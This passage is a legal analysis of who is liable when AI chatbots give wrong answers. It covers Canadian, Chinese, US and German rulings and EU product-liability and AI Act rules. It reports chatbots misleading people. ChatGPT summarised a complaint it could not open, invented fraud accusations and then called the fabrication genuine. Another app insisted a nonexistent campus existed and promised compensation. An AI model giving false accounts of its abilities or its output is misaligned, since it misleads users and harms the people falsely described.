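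A specific notice might have changed the finding on reliance. If the chatbot had displayed "This assistant can make mistakes. The rules on our bereavement page apply", Moffatt would have known which source to trust. A general "can make mistakes" warning would have helped less. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls a disclaimer "one fact in the reliance analysis". It suggests that a general warning may count for less when a company puts a chatbot in an official app, invites important questions, has it answer without qualification and makes human staff hard to reach.

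It is also doubtful that the case involved a hallucination, although PYMNTS presents it as one. Moffatt used the chatbot about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was. It may have displayed text that an employee had written. A company can easily check such text before publishing it, but nobody can read every answer a language model might give in advance. Rivers's view that a company is responsible for its whole website covers both kinds of chatbot, but reasonable care could mean something different for each.

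### An award that seems to be $20 too low

The award was $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Rivers calculated the damages as the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that this fare was about $380 each way. The airline offered no other figure, so Rivers inferred that it had no evidence of one. He then added taxes and charges.

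By Rivers's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but he used $1,630.36. He also calculated that the outbound flight would have cost $474.23 at the bereavement fare, but the amounts he listed add up to $464.23. Each error reduced the award by $10. Moffatt had subtracted two $380 fares from the correct total and claimed the difference of $880.36, which Rivers wrongly changed to $870.36.

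### A campus that did not exist

In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot app about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan, in south-western China. The app gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and added, in City News Service's translation, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". It admitted the error only after he supplied admissions information from the college's website. It also suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which handles online disputes. He sued the company behind the app there for 9,999 yuan.

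The court published its account of the case on 29 December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) dates the ruling itself to that day, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. The January date can't be right, because the judgment had already taken effect by the time of the court's account, according to the account's title. The ruling was probably somewhat older than the account. The full judgment was not public when CTILS published its article in February 2026.

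The court first held that the promise of 100,000 yuan bound nobody, for reasons set out in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't make a commitment itself or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model to set or communicate its intentions, and there was no evidence that it had agreed to be bound by the output. Neither general social attitudes nor business practice made it reasonable for Liang to rely on a randomly generated promise.

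Liang also claimed that the false information itself had harmed him. The court decided this claim under the Chinese Civil Code's general rule that a person is liable only if at fault. It rejected strict product liability, under which a producer can be liable for a defect without being at fault, because it regarded the app as a service. The app had no specific purpose or workable quality standard, its output was not usually highly dangerous, and the provider could not sufficiently foresee or control that output. The court also worried that strict liability would hold back the AI industry.

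Liang argued that the error had made him miss the chance to apply and incur expenses checking the information and suing. The court found no proof of these losses, and it found that the false information had not materially affected his decision about applying. He had checked the app's claim against an official source, as companies ask users to do, and found the mistake himself.

### What the court required of a warning

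The court held that the provider had to screen strictly for illegal content, warn users about the service's limits, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in 浙江法治报 that the first of these is a duty to achieve a result, so the provider is at fault as soon as the system produces illegal content. For accuracy, the provider only has to make reasonable efforts. In Liang's case, these efforts included retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and uses them to write its answer.

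According to CTILS, an adequate warning has three parts:

1. The provider must explain the service's limits, including that AI generated the content and that it may be inaccurate.
2. The notice must be in a conspicuous place.
3. For professional questions involving personal safety or property, the provider must also give a prominent and direct caution at a suitable time and place.

The company had put notices on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the chatbot screen. A later article, 浙江法治报 (2026), quotes one as "内容仅供参考，请仔细甄别" (roughly, "Content is for reference only; please examine it carefully"). The court decided that the company had met its duty to warn.

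These requirements concern what the provider displays, so a notice can satisfy them even if few people read or act on it. Requiring a caution at the right moment is more promising, because such a caution resembles the specific cues that seemed to help users more than general warnings did.

It is less clear which questions need such a caution. CTILS refers to personal and property safety, while the first article in 浙江法治报 refers to "重大利益" (major interests). A question about college admissions probably doesn't involve safety, but an applicant could lose a place by acting on a wrong answer. If the test is major interests, Liang might have had a good argument that he needed more than the standing notice.

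The court said that providers of services that extend into healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements and take special measures to protect users. A general chatbot that people also ask about their symptoms is hard to classify. It isn't sold as a medical service, but a user who follows its advice on chest pain faces the same danger as a user of a medical chatbot.

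### Why one customer won and the other lost

The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that only Moffatt proved a loss. He had paid for two flights because of what the chatbot told him. Liang could not show that he had relied on the false information to his detriment, so he would probably have lost under the Canadian test too.

The legal rules in the two cases differ less than the outcomes do. Both rulings required fault, so a chatbot's error was not enough by itself to make the company liable. But an airline describing its own refund rule must do more to meet the standard of reasonable care than a company whose general chatbot answers questions about every college in the country. Air Canada had the correct rule on its website and only had to make the chatbot match it.

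The promise of 100,000 yuan complicates this comparison, since it also concerned what the chatbot's company would do. Its content and setting made it hard to believe. A 90-day period for claiming a refund is ordinary, and customers use an airline's website to look up such rules. Few people would expect a company to let a general chatbot award someone 100,000 yuan for a mistake about a campus.

The Hangzhou court's reasoning could allow a different result if a company's official support chatbot promises a refund, because the company arguably does use the chatbot to communicate its intentions. Other Chinese cases suggest that such a company would also have to take more care. Mondaq's *AI“犯错”，谁之过？* compares Liang's case with two from the same court in which the provider lost. In one, a platform that let users train image models on pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, had to pay 30,000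 yuan. In the other, a writing tool produced fake first-person reviews for the social network Xiaohongshu, and the first-instance court ordered its operator to pay 200,000 yuan. The appeal court in the second case considered, among other things, whether the service was built for a particular setting and run for profit. Both would be true of an airline's chatbot, but the two cases concerned copyright and unfair competition, not wrong information given to a customer.

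### How much weight the rulings carry

Neither ruling binds courts in general. The Civil Resolution Tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today points out, and its decisions are not binding precedents. Rivers also decided *Moffatt* without an oral hearing, and an employee represented Air Canada, so nobody tested the legal arguments closely. Steve Hedley, in the same email discussion as Low, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. PYMNTS therefore overstates the case when it reports that *Moffatt* "established" companies' liability for what their AI systems tell people. Its headline refers to "courts", but the article describes only this one ruling.

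*Moffatt* is still a useful example of how a judge might apply ordinary negligence law to a chatbot. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that an English court would reason in much the same way, but lists the effect of warnings and disclaimers among the questions courts have not yet answered.

The Hangzhou ruling is a first-instance judgment that neither side appealed, so no higher court reviewed it. Chinese courts don't have to follow such a judgment as they would a statute, although Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* says it set a precedent. The ruling has still gained some influence, and in June 2026 the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences included it in a selection of outstanding AI cases.

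China's highest court has since supported the fault standard. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on AI disputes, which National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* describes as guidance to lower courts on applying existing law. Under the text, reproduced in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*, liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Courts should consider how people use the system, how transparent it is, what risks it poses and what its developer or provider did to prevent harm. A prominent notice could count in the provider's favour, but the provision doesn't make it a complete defence. Product liability still applies to physical AI products, such as robots.

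In at least one later Chinese case, the provider was liable for an AI hallucination that invented criminal charges. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article from the official newspaper of China's courts, contrasts that case with Liang's. The *Walters* case in the United States and a ruling in Munich also involved false accusations, which can harm people who never opened the chatbot and so had no chance to read its warning.

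## False statements about people who never used the system

A chatbot user who receives a false accusation about a stranger usually can't tell that it is false. The stranger would know at once, but doesn't see the answer or the warning beside it. The warning to double-check therefore reaches the user, who knows less about the facts and isn't the person the mistake mainly harms.

Courts have begun to decide cases about false AI statements under defamation law and similar rules, which protect people and companies against falsehoods that damage their reputation. A judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because of its disclaimers, and a court in Munich ruled against Google in 2026.

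### The accusation against Mark Walters

Mark Walters is an American radio host and a spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation, which campaigns for gun rights. On 3 May 2023, Fred Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked it to list the accusations. The foundation had filed the complaint against Washington state's attorney general, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Beats The Charge*.

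OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) gives the company's account of the conversation. ChatGPT first replied that it could not access the internet or read documents, and suggested a lawyer. When Riehl kept trying, ChatGPT said in one answer that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit. But in another it said that it could analyse publicly accessible files on the internet, which could have led a less wary reader to think it had read the complaint. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) describes how, after several attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

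OpenAI had also shown Riehl several notices. To enter the site, he had to click on a warning that the system could generate incorrect information and was "not intended to give advice". The early version of ChatGPT's standing notice appeared under the text box. In its terms of use, OpenAI told him to evaluate the accuracy of output and not to rely on its models as his only source of legal advice.

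Riehl asked ChatGPT whether the summary was real or fabricated, and it replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters. Schwartz had received similar false reassurance about invented cases, but Riehl had the real complaint and told ChatGPT that its description didn't match. Riehl knew within about 90 minutes that the accusation was invented, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on American law professor Eric Goldman's blog. The head of the foundation also confirmed to him that it was false.

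Few readers are as well placed to check an accusation as Riehl was. He had the source, knew that chatbots invent things, and ran a website that had published more than 50 articles by Walters.

The next day, Riehl and Walters each tried the same request, and ChatGPT didn't mention Walters to either of them. By using ChatGPT, Walters also accepted OpenAI's terms, but he had taken no part in the earlier conversation that accused him.

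### Why Walters lost

Walters sued OpenAI. On 19 May 2025, Judge Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled for the company without a trial, on three grounds.

One ground for the ruling was that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the summary as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, Walters had to show that the summary could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts" about him. Cason considered how it would have appeared to a reasonable reader who, like Riehl, knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction and had seen repeated disclaimers. AEI, an American think tank, adds that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link and had no information about the period in question. Cason concluded that such a reader would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it, and Riehl in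 fact did not believe it.

Another ground was that Walters had not shown fault. To prove negligence, he needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. Cason also classified him as a public figure, so he had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An expert for OpenAI described its efforts to prevent such errors and warn users about them as industry-leading, and Walters presented no evidence against this.

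Walters also had no damages to recover. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and this ruled out the damages that courts sometimes presume in defamation cases. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

### One disclaimer used twice

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it on the first two grounds. They were part of the reason a reader like Riehl would doubt the accusation, and evidence that OpenAI had taken care.

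Walters had argued that OpenAI's warnings proved it was at fault. In a filing quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he said it was hard to imagine a defendant showing "more awareness that it was circulating false information". Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise, anyone operating a language model would be liable for every error, however careful they were.

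This answer is convincing but incomplete. OpenAI knew that some of ChatGPT's answers would be false, which is different from knowing that this one was. But the more errors a company expects, the more reason it has to prevent them, and warning users does little to protect the people those errors are about. Suppose 1,000 people read a false accusation and a notice raises the share who reject it from 50% to 60%. The other 400 still believe it, and unlike them, the accused person had no chance to guard against the error.

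A better precaution would have been to stop ChatGPT from summarising a document it couldn't open. It responded several times that it couldn't open the document, then produced a summary anyway. Walters might have had a stronger negligence case with evidence that a reasonable developer would have prevented this, but he would still have had to prove actual malice and a loss.

Goldman thinks the lawsuit is too weak to offer much guidance. He notes that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing such cases. He also worries about judging care by industry standards, because OpenAI is large enough to set them.

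### Customers who believed the accusation

A Minnesota solar installer, Wolf River Electric, claims the kind of harm that Walters lacked. Its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no government had ever sued it.

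Wolf River and four of its officers sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and over Google's automatic search suggestions. They say they lost contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025). Their complaint alleges that none of the pages Google linked to reported the lawsuit Google described, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. If so, a customer who opened the links would have found no support for the accusation.

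But customers had little reason to open them. Suppose a homeowner has similar quotes from two installers and reads that the state has sued one of them. She can choose the other at almost no extra cost, so spending half an hour searching court records would mainly benefit the accused installer, which might otherwise lose a $20,000 contract. People reading about a stranger often lack the personal interest in finding errors that people have when they ask about medicine doses or legal deadlines, so a request to double-check is likely to work even less well.

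Landymore reports in *Pants on Fire* that the case moved to federal court at Google's request in June 2025. The move decided only which court would hear the case. It is unclear where the case stands now, and the claims about cancelled contracts remain allegations.

In a similar lawsuit, a Delaware judge refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss a claim by Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, that Google's AI had repeatedly accused him of crimes. Google doesn't contend that the statements were true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports that Starbuck relied partly on an answer from the AI that 2,843,917 people had seen false statements about him.

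Google objected that Starbuck treated its AI as unreliable except when it helped him. The objection is sensible because a chatbot's account of its own past output is poor evidence. The judge let the claim proceed because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether the alleged facts are conceivable. Starbuck also alleged that at least two people had approached him about false statements they had received.

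### Two publishers and a "scam"

The Munich case also concerned AI Overviews. The Regional Court of Munich I decided it on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026, 26 O 869/26). The claimants were a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and a related publisher of books and magazines. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", meaning "scam".

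A search on 20 January 2026 produced an AI Overview that began by stating that Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to other companies, claimed they lured customers into unwanted subscriptions, and gave readers advice on what to do. A search six days later produced a similar text. Both texts cited a law firm's warning that was about another business and didn't mention the publishers.

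Google argued that it was only displaying information from other people's websites. German courts had long treated search engines as indirect contributors to harm caused by the pages they list, so a search engine had to act only after someone told it about an obvious violation. The Munich court held that this protection didn't apply because the AI Overview was Google's own statement.

The court gave several reasons. The overview answered the question in its own words, beginning with "Yes", and arranged the material under headings that none of the sources used. Above all, it contained claims that were in none of the sources, including the connection with the other companies. Google alone controlled the system and could compare its text with the cited pages without contacting their authors. The court also pointed out that the publishers couldn't sue those authors over claims they had never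 made, so they might have had no remedy if Google wasn't responsible.

The invented claims are the strongest reason, since nobody else could have written them. The argument from wording and structure applies much more widely, because every summary has its own wording, even one that accurately repeats a falsehood from a website. The court applied its reasoning to some claims that customer reviews might have supported, such as that the shop failed to unlock digital content people had paid for. It held that Google had adopted these claims by wording them itself.

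The court issued a preliminary injunction ordering Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages, and the publishers didn't have to prove that Google was at fault.

### "Users can check the links"

At the hearing, Google argued that users generally know not to trust AI blindly and can check an overview against the linked pages. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker isn't normally released from liability just because others could disprove the statement through further research.

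The court drew on German press law, under which a newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, as long as the headline makes sense on its own. Many people read only the front page. The court thought an AI Overview was similar, because it gives a complete answer that people can understand without opening anything else.

The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone treated it as unreliable and had to check every link. Google had cited the usefulness of AI Overviews in its defence, so it could hardly also rely on readers to do the work the overviews were supposed to save them. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reports that an editor at the technology publication The Information called the ruling defensible on this ground.

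The court based its view of readers on legal precedents rather than on studies of how people use AI Overviews. Some evidence supports that view. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites research on 300,000 search terms that found clicks on top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an AI Overview appeared. This suggests that many people stop at the overview, though it doesn't show how many of them believe what they read there.

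The links would have helped a reader who did open them, since the first source didn't mention the publishers. But that reader could still have concluded that the evidence was on another page, and confirming that no source supports an accusation takes much longer than finding one that does.

### No ruling on an error notice

The Munich judgment contains no finding that a disclaimer was insufficient, although some press reports claim the court found this. The judgment describes a label reading "Übersicht mit KI" ("AI Overview"), symbols that open lists of sources, and a three-dot menu that leads to a box with further explanations. It doesn't mention a notice that the overview might be wrong. The court even counted it against Google that the text gave no sign of being unreliable.

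The court rejected the argument that users already know AI makes mistakes and can follow the links. The box behind the three dots may have contained a caution, but the judgment doesn't quote one, and a reader would have had to click to see it.

It is therefore unclear how the court would treat a visible notice. A line reading "AI can make mistakes" above the overview would weaken the finding that readers had no reason to check, but it wouldn't affect the principle that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if others could disprove it. The notice would also be hard to reconcile with an answer that begins with an unqualified "Yes".

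### What the publishers failed to prove

The court treated the statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects even unfounded opinions, but this one rested mainly on the false connection with other companies. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and didn't express anybody's conviction.

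Other statements were factual and damaging, so Google had to show that they were true. It pointed to customer reviews complaining about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court held that unverified reviews by unknown people didn't prove the statements, and it treated the statements as false for the purposes of the case. It did not find that the publishers' customer service was good.

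The publishers lost on two statements. One was that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court didn't think this was damaging enough for Google to have to prove it was true, and the publishers offered no evidence that it was false.

The other claim was that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court found that neither overview contained this claim and that readers could at most have inferred it. This is puzzling because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning readers of a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. Perhaps the court thought the warning described the scheme and not the publishers, but the court didn't explain this.

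### The planned appeal and a different view from Berlin

Foo (2026), in *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, reports that Google disagrees with the judgment and plans to appeal. Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* criticizes Google for not explaining how it distinguishes the two. Despite its headline, that article also reports only a plan to appeal, and it is unclear whether Google has since appealed.

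Other German courts may not follow Munich. On 1 June 2026, the Regional Court of Berlin II rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. It reasoned that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites and that the search engine only provides the technical framework. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

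*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by the German law firm Grünecker, supports the Berlin approach. It argues that search engines have always selected and arranged information automatically, so a company shouldn't be considered the author of a result just because its search engine writes it in sentences. It also warns that companies would suppress too many answers if they were liable for all of them.

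The second concern is serious, because an overview that accurately warns people about a real scam is valuable. But the Berlin view works best when the summary matches its sources. Readers may trust an accusation more if they believe it comes from other websites, and in the Munich case that belief was wrong because the connection was invented.

### Whose understanding counts

The Georgia and Munich rulings imagine very different readers.

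| | *Walters* | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text appeared | A journalist's own chat | A public search page |
| Reader whose understanding counted | A reasonable person in Riehl's position | An ordinary user, who may read only the overview |
| Signs that the text might be wrong | Several notices, and ChatGPT's replies about the link | None in the text, according to the court |
| What the accused wanted | Money | An order against repeating the claims |
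| Proof of fault | Required | Not required |

Cason's choice of reader is easy to defend on the facts. Defamation law protects a person's reputation, and the only person known to have received this accusation rejected it. If the court had held OpenAI liable because a more trusting reader might have believed the accusation, Walters would have received compensation for harm that never happened.

It would be dangerous to apply the judge's reasoning to everyone who has seen a notice. Riehl had the real document and had often been warned, but an ordinary user may have seen only the warning under the text box. The experiments on warnings give little reason to assume that such a user will check an answer. If courts treated every user like Riehl, a company could defeat a claim with a notice that the accused person never saw and most readers ignored.

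The Munich court's choice also suits the facts of its case. Google shows AI Overviews to the general public, including people who know nothing about the business they are looking up, so it can't assume they have Riehl's knowledge. The approach's weakness is that it could ignore careful readers and might make a company responsible for text that nobody took seriously. This matters less for an injunction, which only stops the company from repeating a false statement, than for damages.

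The two rulings are therefore more compatible than they appear from their outcomes. A Georgia court could find that Wolf River's customers reasonably believed what they read, because they were very different readers from Riehl. The Munich publishers would have found it harder to win damages in Georgia, where they would have had to prove fault and a loss.

### When the accused person finds out

The publishers could at least have shown that Google knew about the problem. Their lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process the complaint at that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

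The Munich court left open whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, but held that after a complaint Google had to compare the text with its sources, even if the violation wasn't obvious. This is a reasonable minimum, because a company that can't research every person it might mention can still reread one overview and open the pages it cites. One correction can also prevent further harm to the publishers, since later readers would otherwise see the same text.

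But the accused person can complain only after learning about the statement. Walters found out because Riehl knew him, and Wolf River found out because former customers explained why they had cancelled. Someone who loses a job or a tenancy over an invented accusation may never hear the reason. Even a person who suspects something can't reliably check by asking the chatbot, since ChatGPT didn't repeat the accusation against Walters when given the same request a day later.

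Google eventually showed different overviews for searches about the Munich publisher. At least one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

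## European rules on warnings, human oversight and defective products

The Munich court didn't have to decide whether a visible error notice would have mattered. A new EU law on defective products deals with warnings directly, but only for certain kinds of harm. The EU's AI Act instead requires trained people to oversee some systems. An Italian regulator has used consumer law to demand better warnings, and a privacy group has argued that no warning can excuse false statements about a person.

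### What makes a product defective

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers software, including AI systems that people use online, even for free. The old rules left it unclear whether software counted as a product, according to AboutPharma's *Responsabilità da prodotto difettoso e dispositivi medici*.

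A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large can expect, whereas the judge in *Walters* considered a reader who knew as much as Riehl. Courts must also consider how the manufacturer presents the product and its foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration.

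Warnings are part of a product's presentation, so they can affect how much safety people expect. But according to one of the directive's recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting EU law), warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect.

A label that tells people to dilute a cleaning product can make the product safe because people can follow the instruction. The warning "AI can make mistakes" doesn't do the same for a chatbot when users have no practical way to check its answers.

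A company also can't assume that people will obey its notice. Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical advice, but it can easily foresee that some will.

### A wrong dose under a disclaimer

Suppose a chatbot released in Germany in 2027 tells a man that he can take twice the safe daily dose of a painkiller. A line under the text box reads "AI can make mistakes. Check important info." He follows the advice for several days, damages his liver, and loses €10,000 in wages and medical costs.

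The Product Liability Directive covers his kind of injury, and the compensation includes lost income and medical expenses. Whether he can also claim for pain and suffering depends on national law.

He has to prove that the chatbot was defective, which could be difficult because the company holds the evidence. If he shows that his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of medical answers. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect if he shows that one is likely but the case is too complex for him to prove fully. He wouldn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

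A third presumption applies to an "obvious malfunction", such as a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The man could argue that a dangerous dose is an equally obvious malfunction. The company would reply that every chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers and that one mistake doesn't show an unsafe design. That argument would be weaker if the company's own tests had shown frequent dosing errors.

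Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude the company's liability to an injured person, so terms of use with a "use at your own risk" clause or a $10 cap like Microsoft's would not affect this claim.

The company might have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Its disclaimer would make this harder to argue, since it shows the company knew the chatbot could be wrong. But the defence concerns the particular defect, so the company could still claim that nobody could have found the flaw behind this answer.

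The disclaimer could also help the company because a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm. The company could point out that it had told the man to check and that the correct dose was on the leaflet in the packet. If the court put 30% of the responsibility on him, he would receive €7,000. The directive doesn't give a formula for such reductions. If courts treated every failure to double-check as negligence, disclaimers would regain much of the protective effect that the recital rules out. It would be fairer to ask whether the user had a usable check, as Scanlon's view suggests, and the man did have the leaflet.

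The result changes if he gives the dose to his young daughter and she falls ill. A third party's conduct doesn't reduce what the company owes the injured person, so his failure to read the leaflet shouldn't reduce her compensation. National law may let the company recover part of the money from him. The directive therefore gives more protection to people who never saw the disclaimer than to the user who saw it.

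### A defect or only information?

The company's best argument may be that the wrong dose is information rather than a product. According to another recital of the Product Liability Directive, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem under the old rules in the *Krone* case of 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

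A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software itself produces the advice. The man could argue that the defect is in a program that generates dangerous answers, and that the wrong dose is only evidence of it. KI Codex, a small blog, similarly describes AI output as a possible symptom of defective software. The directive also recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot writes answers when it runs.

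The company could reply that if an e-book and a chatbot contain the same wrong sentence, it is arbitrary to hold only the chatbot's maker liable without fault. But a publisher can have someone check a finished book, whereas the company alone controls how its chatbot answers questions nobody has asked before. The man's argument seems stronger, at least if he can show a pattern of unsafe answers and not just one false sentence. No court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

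Press articles that suggest chatbot answers fall outside the rules don't settle the question. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives the example of bad career advice, which would usually cause only financial loss. The directive doesn't cover that loss even if the software is defective. Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt* reports that a wrong answer isn't enough by itself and that the claimant also needs a safety defect and a type of damage that the law covers. The man with the damaged liver could meet both requirements.

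The question matters less when an agent acts. If it deletes a family's photos, the harm comes from a command the software ran and doesn't depend on anyone believing what it wrote.

### Which losses the directive covers

The Product Liability Directive would not cover most of the losses in the earlier cases, even if they had happened in the EU under the new rules.

| Loss | Covered if a defect caused it? | Reason |
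|---|---|---|
| Injury from a wrong dose | Yes | Personal injury |
| Family photos deleted by an agent | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost | Private data |
| Lemkin's business database | No | Data used for professional purposes |
| Moffatt's extra airfare | No | Purely financial loss |
| Walters's reputation | No | Not a listed type of damage |

A false accusation could support a claim if it caused medically recognised psychological harm, though the victim would still have to prove a defect. Data used for any professional purpose is excluded from compensation. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) mistakenly describes the exclusion as covering only data used exclusively for professional purposes, which is the rule for other property.

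People whose losses the directive doesn't cover must rely on contract law, negligence or other national rules. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, Italian law has, since 30 September 2026, given people harmed by an AI system new rights to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and a direct claim against liability insurers.

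### Unfinished national laws

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

Germany and Italy have since completed their laws, bringing the total to at least four countries. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), and Italy published its decree on 21 November, according to Innovation Post's *Prodotti difettosi, ecco come cambiano le regole sulla responsabilità dei fabbricanti*. Austria's bill was still in consultation in November. Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability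 Directive* (2026). In countries that miss the deadline, an injured person may at first have to rely on the old national rules.

The new laws will also differ between countries. According to Covington (2025, updated June 2026), nine countries had chosen to keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft left it out. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden also dropped the word "excessive" when describing the difficulties a claimant must face before a court presumes a defect. The man with the wrong dose might therefore win more easily in Finland than in Germany.

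The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summary gives the rules' start date as "after 9 December 2026", but AboutPharma reports that a correction in May changed this to after 8 December. The rules therefore cover products placed on the market on 9 December, as does the German act.

The date a product reached the market determines which rules cover it, even if the harm occurs later, so a chatbot launched before the new rules apply may remain under the old ones. A substantial modification, including one made through an update, can bring it under the new rules. Early cases could depend on whether replacing the model behind an existing chatbot is such a modification.

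### The trained overseer in the AI Act

The AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm, not to compensate people for it. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as some AI in medical devices.

The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 names. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because a second person may approve work without checking it, as in *Mata*, where a second lawyer signed the filing without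 reading the cases.

The organisation that uses the system chooses the overseer, such as a recruiter who reviews an AI ranking of job applicants. The organisation must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the task.

An ordinary chatbot user is usually not an overseer in this sense. Mondaq places chatbots among limited-risk systems, which mainly face transparency duties, and the Act's duties for organisations that use AI don't apply to personal, non-professional use. A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain has not been trained or assigned to oversee it. This could change if a company used a general chatbot to rank job applicants, because that is a high-risk use.

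The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, including the requirement for trained human overseers, to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 50, the rule that applies to most chatbots, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That could help a customer who mistakes an airline's chatbot for an employee, but ChatGPT users already know they are using AI. The article also doesn't require a notice that answers may be wrong.

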